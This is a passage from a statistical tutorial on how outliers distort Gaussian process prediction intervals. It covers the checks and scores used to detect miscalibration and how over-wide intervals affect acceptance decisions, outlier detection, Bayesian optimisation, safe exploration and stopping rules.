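| Median difference | 3.40 | 0.540 | 2.28 | 0.563 |
| Qₙ | 9.68 | 1.624 | 1.87 | 0.488 |

The standard variogram has the best mean in both surveys, but its median of 0.180 in the first survey implies intervals about 59% too wide for a typical site, since √(0.455/0.180) = 1.59. Lark and colleagues simulated how far the median would vary by chance if the model were right, and found a 95% range of 0.376 to 0.546 for the first survey. The standard variogram's median is far below this range, while the average square root is close to the target. The robust variograms have large means because the outliers are still among the values the model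 has to predict.

Robust estimation does not always give intervals the right width. Qₙ resists outliers well in theory, but its median of 1.624 in the first survey implies intervals only about half as wide as they should be. The analysts chose the average square root because the check showed that it performed most consistently across the two surveys.

The statistic can also be approximated for the surfaces with a tenth of their training values doubled. The approximation in the table is the square of the median absolute error that Mukangango and colleagues report, divided by their median predictive variance.

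| Training data and method | Smoothness 0.1 | Smoothness 0.5 | Smoothness 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, standard loss | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Corrupted, standard loss | 0.30 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| Corrupted, pseudo-Huber loss | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.020 |
| Corrupted, down-sampling | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

On the smoothest surface, the pseudo-Huber loss and down-sampling have almost the same coverage, 98.0% and 98.8%. But the medians imply that intervals for a typical test value are nearly five times too wide with the pseudo-Huber loss and about twice too wide with down-sampling.

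Even when the median is low, shrinking every interval may not work. On these surfaces, predictions are accurate for most test values but poor for a few next to doubled values, and an interval narrow enough for the typical value would miss many of those few. The low median then indicates that a single width suits neither group.

### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it back to work from 1968 and 1972. Their report became a widely cited journal article in 2007. For an interval from l to u with permitted miss rate α, and an observed value y, the score is

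S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y lies outside the interval)

The distance is zero if y is inside the interval. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so a value 0.1 outside adds 4 to the score. Lower scores are better in this form. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front so that higher is better, while most recent work uses the lower-is-better form, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

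Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get the best expected score by quoting the interval they believe. For an interval of half-width h centred on the prediction, with residual r, the expected score is 2h plus 2/α times the average amount by which |r| exceeds h. As h increases, the first term rises at a rate of 2 and the second falls at a rate of (2/α) P(|r| > h). The two rates balance when P(|r| > h) = α, which is when the interval has its nominal coverage of 1 − α.

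Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on a simulated series in which the spread of each value depends on the previous value. They compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts. The scores below have the minus sign removed.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, given the previous value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
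| Smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Coverage does not distinguish the three intervals. Width alone would favour the last, even though it shrinks to a single point when the spread is greatest and so fails when uncertainty matters. Only the score ranks the correct interval first.

In the running example, an interval with the correct half-width scores 0.47 on clean readings, one twice as wide scores 0.78, and one half as wide scores 0.89. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) likewise notes that the score gives a larger penalty to narrow intervals that miss than to wide ones that do not. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* strengthens this preference by adding a further penalty for misses when coverage falls below an acceptable minimum, with no matching penalty when coverage is too high.

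### The verdict depends on the target

The score is best for the interval that is correct for the readings in the test set, so outliers in that set can reverse the result. The table compares the wide and narrow models of the running example. It includes the continuous ranked probability score, which combines the errors at all levels into one number and is also better when lower.

| Score and test readings | Narrow model | Wide model |
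| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% interval score, clean | 0.47 | 1.29 |
| 95% interval score, contaminated | 2.93 | 2.54 |
| 50% interval score, clean | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 50% interval score, contaminated | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Ranked probability score, clean | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| Ranked probability score, contaminated | 0.125 | 0.145 |

On clean readings, the narrow model scores better by every measure. On contaminated readings, a tenth of which are corrupted, the wide model scores better at the 95% level, because each corrupted reading outside the narrow interval adds a penalty of 40 times its distance from the nearer edge. Corrupted readings account for 2.51 of the narrow model's interval score of 2.93. For a 95% interval on these readings, the wide model is close to the best possible. The narrow model still scores better at the 50% level and on average over all levels, since it describes the other nine-tenths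 of the readings much better.

A fairly small share of corrupted test readings can change which model scores better at the 95% level. If the fitted widths stay the same, the narrow model scores better when less than 6.8% of the test readings are corrupted, and the wide model scores better above that share. The comparison is also noisy when the test data are contaminated. With 100 contaminated test readings, the expected difference between the two scores is 0.39, with a standard error of about 0.43. With 100 clean readings, the expected difference is 0.83, with a standard error of about 0.04.

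*Robust Estimation of the Variogram* (Cressie and Hawkins, 1980) covers the same problem in geostatistics. Cressie and Hawkins simulated series in which each value is 0.6 times the previous one plus a random disturbance. With Gaussian disturbances, the standard estimate of the variance of the step between consecutive values averaged 1.27, and the true variance was 1.25. When a tenth of the disturbances had three times the usual standard deviation, the standard estimate averaged 2.21 and the true variance was 2.25. The simple robust estimate averaged 1.85 for these contaminated series, so it underestimated the variance in the recorded data.

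Cressie and Hawkins defended the bias by arguing that they were interested in a smooth underlying process, observed with error. If only the errors have outliers, as when a broken thermometer gives false readings without changing the temperature, a robust variogram understates the error variance but leaves the estimated structure of the process intact. Their own simulation does not quite fit this defence, because its outliers enter the process and affect later values.

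### When the test set may contain outliers

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data usually has the same faults. Genton (1998), in *Highly Robust Variogram Estimation*, cites a rule of thumb that 10% to 15% of measured values are outliers. An analyst should therefore first decide whether the interval must cover the next recorded reading or an uncorrupted value. For recorded readings, the raw test set is appropriate, and the 95% interval score is a fair measure if the set is large.

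If the target is clean values, the median of r²/v still works on a raw test set, within limits. If up to a tenth of the test readings are bad, however they are wrong, the median for a correct model must lie between 0.35 and 0.58, apart from sampling error. The lower limit applies if every bad reading lies very close to its prediction, and the upper limit if every bad reading lies far away. The wide model's 0.052 and the 0.180 for cobalt are both far below this range.

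High-level coverage needs more care because the narrow model's intervals cover 87% of raw readings, which looks like overconfidence even though the model is right for clean values. Papritz similarly warns that when errors have long tails, the standard errors from georob's robust method are probably too small for the raw readings it predicts in cross-validation.

The check becomes circular if the model being tested is used to decide which suspicious test readings to delete. If the analyst removes every reading more than three of the model's own standard deviations from its prediction, the narrow model's coverage rises from 87% to 94.5% and the wide model's from 94.8% to 98%. Both then seem acceptable because each model's own predictions determined which readings it was tested on. Any deletion rule should be based on outside evidence, such as a maintenance log, a duplicate measurement or a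 second instrument.

Practitioners often cross-validate with hyperparameters fitted to all the data, which Papritz calls unsound because the held-out readings have already influenced the interval. Refitting them for each held-out set avoids this. Papritz also prefers holding out compact blocks of neighbouring locations when assessing a model, which reduces the masking described earlier.

Two fits can be compared without a test set. Genton suggests estimating the variogram with both the standard and a robust method, and investigating further if the two estimates differ much. In the running example, the ordinary standard deviation of the errors is 0.33, while an estimate based on the median absolute error is 0.11. On clean data, both would be about 0.1. The gap shows that a minority of readings accounts for most of the variance, but not whether those readings are faults or real events.

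The most direct solution is to verify some test readings independently, and a few can be enough if the analyst looks at the 50% interval. Suppose someone checks 20 thermometers by hand. A correct 95% interval contains all 20 readings more than a third of the time, so finding all 20 inside it would not show that the model's intervals are too wide. A correct 50% interval contains about 10 of them, and the chance that it contains 19 or more is about one in 50,000. The wide model's 50% interval would contain 19 or 20 about nine times in ten.

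## What over-wide intervals do to decisions

An over-wide interval does harm only when someone acts on it. In many uses of a Gaussian process, a rule turns the interval into an action, such as approving a product, repairing a sensor or choosing the next experiment. The harm from the extra width depends on that rule.

### Accepting or rejecting against a limit

Suppose a cold store passes inspection if one reading from a sound thermometer is below a limit T. The manager approves a store for inspection only if the whole 95% interval lies below the limit:

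approve if m + h < T

Suppose a store is predicted to be 0.4 degrees below the limit, with the same noise as in the running example. With the correct half-width of 0.20, the upper edge of the interval is 0.20 degrees below the limit, so the manager approves. The refitted half-width of 0.65 moves that edge to 0.25 degrees above the limit, so the manager refuses. A sound thermometer would read above the limit only about once in 32,000 inspections, but the chance is 11% under the refitted model.

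The extra width changes the decision only for stores predicted to be between 0.20 and 0.65 degrees below the limit, but there can be many of them. Mukangango and colleagues measured a half-width of about 1.03 on the smoothest surface with a tenth of its training values doubled, while the surface has a standard deviation of 1. If the limit is one standard deviation above the mean, 84% of the surface is below it. Assuming that the predictions follow the surface closely, the rule would approve only 49% of the surface with that half-width. It would approve 72% with a half-width of 0.42, which is enough to contain 95% of the clean test values there.

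The refusal is correct if the inspector's thermometer is as unreliable as the ones that supplied the training data. The next reading then has a 3.4% chance of exceeding the limit, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval allows above its upper end.

### Detecting bad readings

Engineers often flag a reading when it lies more than three estimated standard deviations from the prediction:

flag if |y − m| > 3σ̂

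At the true noise level of the running example, this rule catches 76% of the corrupted readings. At the refitted noise level of 0.33, the cutoff is 0.99 and the rule catches only 32%. A thermometer that is 0.9 degrees off, nine times the normal error, passes the check. The bad readings have raised the cutoff used to detect them, which statisticians call masking. They use the same term when clustered bad readings predict one another.

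Masking can hide every corrupted reading. Suppose a share ε of the readings are corrupted, all with errors of size d. The average squared error is then at least εd², so no corrupted reading can lie more than 1/√ε estimated standard deviations from the curve. If more than a ninth of the readings are corrupted, this limit is below three, and the rule flags none of them, however large d is. By the same limit, a single bad reading among nine or fewer can never be flagged. In the running example, the rule flags some corrupted readings only because their errors vary in size.

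A simulation of semiconductor chips shows how much the choice of limit matters. In *Adaptive Outlier Detection for Power MOSFETs Based on Gaussian Process Regression*, Shimozato, Shintani and Sato (2022) simulated a wafer of 519 power transistor chips. The measured property followed a smooth trend across the wafer, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and a fifth of the chips had a defect that shifted the value by 9 to 11 in either direction. They then tested three methods for finding the defective chips.

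| Method | Defective chips found, of 102 | Good chips wrongly flagged, of 417 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pair of limits for the whole wafer | 44 | 33 |
| Comparison with neighbouring chips | 89 | 22 |
| 80% interval of a GP with Student-t noise | 102 | 10 |

The wafer-wide limits were too broad and let most of the defective chips pass, partly because of masking and partly because the limits don't account for the trend. If the chips fill an ellipse around the centre of the trend, the trend contributes about twice as much variance as the defects do.

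If an ordinary GP learned the trend exactly, the defects alone would raise its noise standard deviation from 1 to √(1 + 0.2 × 100.3), or about 4.6. Its 80% interval, with a half-width of 5.9, would still exclude nearly every defect. Its 95% interval, with a half-width of 9.0, would exclude about four fifths of them, and the three-standard-deviation rule would flag almost none. Even the Student-t interval was far too wide for good chips. It excluded 10 of them, while an 80% interval should exclude about 83. The extra width did no harm in this test because the defects were so large.

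### Choosing the next trial in a search

Bayesian optimisation uses a GP to search for the highest value of an unknown function when each trial is expensive. GP-UCB, described earlier, is one such method and tries the input with the highest upper confidence bound:

m(x) + β√v(x)

Suppose site A has a predicted value of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and site B has 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With β = 2, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.7, so the next trial goes to A. If outliers inflate the signal variance and make both standard deviations 3.3 times too large, A scores 1.13 and B scores 1.62. The trial then goes to B, although under the correct standard deviations the chance that B is the better site is below 1%.

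Multiplying every standard deviation by a factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor, so here the search behaves as if β were 6.6. The usual performance guarantee still holds but is weaker. If every interval m ± β√v contains the true value, the function at the chosen input x falls short of its maximum by at most 2β√v(x), because the maximum cannot exceed the largest upper bound, which is the one at x, and the function at x cannot be below its lower bound. Intervals 3.3 times too wide therefore allow a shortfall 3.3 times as large. If the intervals are too narrow to contain the true values, the guarantee no longer holds.

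An inflated noise variance, by contrast, mainly widens the interval near inputs already tried. If the fitted noise variance is eleven times too large, bringing the standard deviation there down to a given level takes about eleven times as many trials. The search then uses up its trials repeating those inputs.

The experiments with outliers show serious harm, but not how much of it comes from the width of the intervals. In the tests in *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers* (Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt, 2017), the search picks the input with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting trials that don't beat it as zero. If the best result so far is 0.8, the expected improvement is 0.020 at site A and 0.0004 at site B. With standard deviations 3.3 times too large, it is 0.066 at A and 0.085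 at B, so over-wide intervals make this rule switch to the poor site too.

Martinez-Cantin and colleagues searched for the minimum of random functions of eight variables and replaced 10% or 20% of the results with false values between 1 and 2. The search with an ordinary GP got stuck. Student-t noise helped, but a two-step method did better and came close to a search without outliers. This method uses a Student-t GP to identify suspect results, then fits an ordinary GP to the rest. It never discards a result permanently, because later data may show it was good.

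The same method helped a simulated robot learn to walk when some trials failed because of an obstacle that no policy could overcome. When 20% of trials failed this way, the method did about as well as a search with no such failures. It also beat the ordinary search at tuning a neural network without added outliers. The experimenters attribute this to unlucky training runs that already behave like outliers.

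In the tests on random functions, every false value was high and the search was looking for low ones. A false result therefore makes a good region look poor, and the search may leave it however wide the interval is. The harm comes from the shifted mean, and a wider interval can reduce that harm. Suppose a site in a search for high values has a true value of 0.8, but its only reading is 2 too low. With β = 2 and a signal variance of 1, its upper bound is −0.99 at the true noise level and −0.46 at the inflated one. Both bounds are below the true value, but the search would return to the site sooner with the wider interval. The deliberately enlarged bounds described earlier are based on this reasoning.

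Altamirano and colleagues ran searches on four standard test functions with the upper-confidence-bound rule, giving each new trial a 20% chance of a one-sided error. Averaged over ten runs, the total shortfall was smaller with the robust conjugate GP than with the ordinary GP. A Student-t GP did as well as the robust conjugate GP but took orders of magnitude longer. The results were similar when the search maximised the probability of improving on the best input so far.

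The robust conjugate GP gives each reading at least the ordinary noise variance. With the same hyperparameters, its interval for the latent function is therefore never narrower than the ordinary GP's, so its advantage probably came from a better mean. The prediction errors support this. On building energy data, the ordinary GP's mean absolute error rose from 0.03 to 0.54 with one-sided outliers and to 0.25 with outliers on both sides. On yacht drag data, it rose from 0.02 to 0.54 with one-sided outliers and to 0.36 with outliers on both sides. But the two GPs' hyperparameters were refitted separately, so either could have the wider intervals. A cleaner test would rescale the ordinary GP's standard deviations without changing its mean, but neither study did this.

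Intervals that are too narrow can also harm a search. In a plotted example, Martinez-Cantin and colleagues found that the Student-t GP greatly understated the uncertainty in a region with few data. The lower edge of its interval was near −2, compared with −4 for the GP fitted after filtering. A search for low values would have been less likely to sample there.

### Exploring without crossing a safety limit

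In some searches a bad trial can injure a patient or break a machine. The SafeOpt algorithm, by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, starts from a few settings that are known to be safe and tries only settings that it has established as safe. If the function must stay above T, and its value can change by at most L per unit of distance, a new setting x′ joins the permitted set when some permitted setting x satisfies

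m(x) − β√v(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ T

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two. Extra width lowers the left side, so the permitted set grows more slowly. Suppose a permitted setting has a true value 0.5 above the limit, L is 1 and β is 2, and the predicted value is accurate. After one reading with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the lower bound is 0.3 above the limit, and every setting within a distance of 0.3 becomes permitted. With the inflated 0.33, the lower bound is 0.16 below the limit and no setting is added. It takes eleven readings to reach the same distance.

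An inflated signal variance can permanently stop the permitted set from growing. A popular variant in robotics drops L and permits any setting whose own lower bound is above the limit. Suppose one noise-free reading is 0.5 above the limit, the prior mean is at the limit, the kernel is squared exponential and β is again 2. With a signal standard deviation of 1, the lower bound stays above the limit up to 0.25 length scales from the reading. With a signal standard deviation of 3.3, that distance shrinks to 0.076. If the candidate settings are 0.1 length scales apart, the permitted set gains two settings on each side with the smaller standard deviation and none with the larger. Repeating the noise-free trial adds no information, so in the latter case the search is stuck.

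Sui and colleagues warn that overly conservative bounds tend to slow the algorithm considerably. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) shows this effect in an experiment without outliers. To match the overall safety of the other methods over 100 trials, the experimenters limited a competing method to a failure probability of 0.001 per trial. That method became so cautious that it never found the best setting.

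The same paper introduces StageOpt, which first expands the permitted set and then optimises within it. A patient with paralysed limbs used it in 564 trials of spinal cord stimulation over ten weeks. It tried no unsafe pattern, and the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. At half that speed, expansion alone would have taken 600 to 800 iterations. StageOpt's multiplier β contains a term proportional to the noise level, so an inflated noise estimate would widen its bounds through both β and the standard deviation.

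But narrow intervals are dangerous here. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) notes that the bounds with a proven guarantee are usually so wide that programmers replace β with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. In 10,000 runs of SafeOpt on one simulated function with β = 2, 2,862 tried an unsafe setting, whereas none did with a valid β. The valid β includes the function's norm, a measure of its complexity, which was 10 in these simulations, so β must be above 10. By that standard, an interval with β = 2 is still too narrow when outliers have made it 3.3 times too wide, which is equivalent to β = 6.6.

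A valid β requires a bound on the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical way to obtain one. When they set this bound at 2.5, which was too low, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe. Setting it much too high can leave the algorithm stuck. Using a constant β was still usual when *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) appeared, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still defines safety by a lower bound with an adjustable β.

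Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative safety rule that doesn't use the GP's interval. It permits a setting x′ when y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ T, where y is a reading at x and E is the largest error a reading can have. An inflated variance or a shifted GP mean then can't affect safety, but outliers still matter because E has to cover them. In the running example, E = 0.3 would cover nearly all clean errors, but about three quarters of the corrupted ones are larger, so a falsely high reading could make a dangerous setting pass the rule. Raising E to 3 would cover nearly all the corrupted errors too, but a reading 0.5 above the limit would no longer permit any new setting.

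### Choosing where to measure, and when to stop

A mapping robot or an automatic laboratory instrument often takes its next measurement where the predictive variance is highest. In a noise-free GP, inflating the signal variance does not change this choice, because it multiplies every predictive variance by the same factor.

An inflated noise variance widens intervals by different factors at different points, so it can change which point has the widest interval. Suppose we have one reading from each of two thermometers placed one length scale apart, and the signal variance is 1. With the correct noise level, the standard deviation of the latent temperature is 0.19 at the midpoint and 0.10 at either thermometer, so the next reading should come from the midpoint. With the inflated noise level, the standard deviation is 0.303 at the midpoint and 0.306 at the thermometers, so a rule that picks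 the point with the largest standard deviation repeats a measurement at a thermometer.

Chen and Liu (2021), in *Informative Planning in the Presence of Outliers*, tested a planner that sends a simulated robot along paths with a high total predictive standard deviation. The robot mapped the elevation of Mount Saint Helens using at most 2,000 samples. Chen and Liu turned 5%, 10% or 15% of the readings into spikes of either sign, one to two times the range of the data.

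When 5% of the readings were spikes, filtering them out made almost no difference. At 10%, the map's error without filtering fell at first, then rose as the robot collected more data. With a perfect filter, the error fell to the lowest level of any method. A standard outlier detector did worse than no filter early on because it discarded correct readings from the steep parts of the volcano, which were the most informative. At 15%, the detector no longer had an advantage over no filtering. Chen and Liu improved the results by sending the robot back to places where the detector had flagged readings.

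Chen and Liu attribute part of the harm to the planner relying on a distorted standard deviation. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because the corrupted, unfiltered readings affect both the path and the final map, and would have made the map worse even if the robot had followed a fixed path.

Over-wide intervals interfere more with deciding when to stop measuring than with deciding where to measure. In the running example, if the noise estimate stays at 0.33, the 95% interval for a new reading cannot be narrower than ±0.65, so a rule that stops when the half-width falls below 0.3 is never satisfied. A rule based on the interval for the latent function can eventually be satisfied, but reaching a half-width of 0.05 at one position takes 168 readings with the inflated noise level, compared with 16 with the correct one. SafeOpt's optional stopping condition uses the interval for the latent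 function.

Thelen, Banko and colleagues (2023) faced this difficulty in *Speeding up high-throughput characterization of materials libraries by active learning*. Their instrument measures electrical resistance on thin metal films whose composition varies from place to place, choosing the points where a GP is most uncertain. They rejected a fixed uncertainty threshold for stopping because the range of uncertainties differs from film to film, depending on the noise and on possible outliers. Their rule compares the average uncertainty with its starting value, so a constant inflation cancels out. After 30 measurements, the instrument stops once the uncertainty is below its starting value and has fallen steadily over ten more. If the uncertainty rises, the count restarts, so a bad reading that widens the intervals midway leads to at least ten extra measurements.

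Over ten films, the rule took 500 measurements in total, compared with 362 when the researchers chose the stopping points by looking at the true map. Thelen and colleagues report that the rule usually takes 1.5 to 4 times as many measurements as necessary. Much of that excess comes from the built-in minimum, not from the uncertainty. Five films stopped at 41 measurements, almost the earliest point possible, and one of them had needed only 10. On one film the rule stopped too early, after 63 measurements when 80 were needed.

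They also simulated short circuits between the instrument's contact pins at three places on each film. The ordinary GP's predictions failed as soon as the instrument measured one of these places. The instrument takes 30 readings at each place, and giving the GP their variance as the noise level for that place solved the problem. The short circuits mainly harmed the predictions, because a false resistance of around a million ohms distorts the whole fitted map.

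### How the two costs decide

Whether extra width is worth having depends on how much worse it is to approve something wrongly than to refuse it wrongly. Let R be the cost of approving a cold store that then fails, divided by the cost of refusing one that would have passed. If the chance of failure is p, approval has the lower expected cost when pR < 1 − p, which is the same as

p < 1/(1 + R)

When the upper edge of a 95% interval is exactly at the limit, the chance of failure is 2.5%. The rule "approve if the interval is below the limit" therefore suits decisions where a wrong approval is 39 times as bad as a wrong refusal (R = 39). Applying the rule to clean readings with the refitted interval amounts to requiring a failure chance below about one in 20 billion, which would be best only if a wrong approval were about 20 billion times as bad as a wrong refusal.

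The total cost also depends on how many stores are near the limit. Suppose their predicted distances from it are evenly spread, with one store for every 0.1 degrees, and the manager requires a margin of z clean standard deviations. The expected cost, in units of one wrong refusal, is then

z + (R + 1)(φ(z) − zΦ(−z))

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(−z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian value exceeds z. For R = 39 this is the 95% interval score in different units. The table compares the margins set by the correct and the refitted 95% intervals with the best margin for each R.

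| Cost ratio R | Best margin | Cost at the best margin | Cost with margin 0.20 | Cost with margin 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 39 | 0.20 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 4.0 | 96 | 6.5 |
| 10 million | 0.52 | 5.4 | 94,000 | 6.5 |

The loss from the wide margin is nearly constant as R grows, because almost all of it comes from wrong refusals, while the loss from the narrow margin rises in proportion to R. When a wrong approval does more harm than about 480 wrong refusals, the wide interval does better than the narrow one. At R = 1,000, doubling the best margin multiplies the loss by 1.8, but halving it multiplies the loss by more than eight.

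This supports a wide margin for dangerous decisions, but the margin can come from applying a larger multiplier to the correct standard deviation. At R = 1,000, the best margin is 0.31, and its cost is about half that of the accidental margin of 0.65. Outliers also widen the interval by an amount unrelated to R. If an analyst chooses a multiplier of 3.09 to suit R = 1,000 and applies it to the inflated standard deviation, the margin is 1.02 and the cost is 10.2, three times the minimum.

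The same equipment can belong at either end of the table. Fiedler and colleagues contrast a robot that a crash would destroy with one for which a crash is only a failed experiment. For the first robot, some excess width is worthwhile protection if the predicted values are sound. For the second, a few crashes are acceptable because bolder trials lead to a better final policy, and the extra caution does more harm than the crashes it prevents would.

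In measurement planning, whether an extra measurement is worthwhile depends on how long it takes and how much harm an inaccurate map would do. Thelen and colleagues welcome the extra measurements their rule requires as a safety margin while laboratories learn to trust the method. Their resistance measurements are fast, and the method saves only 30 to 40 minutes per film. The same excess would add much more time when resistance is measured at a series of temperatures, which takes 20 to 50 hours.
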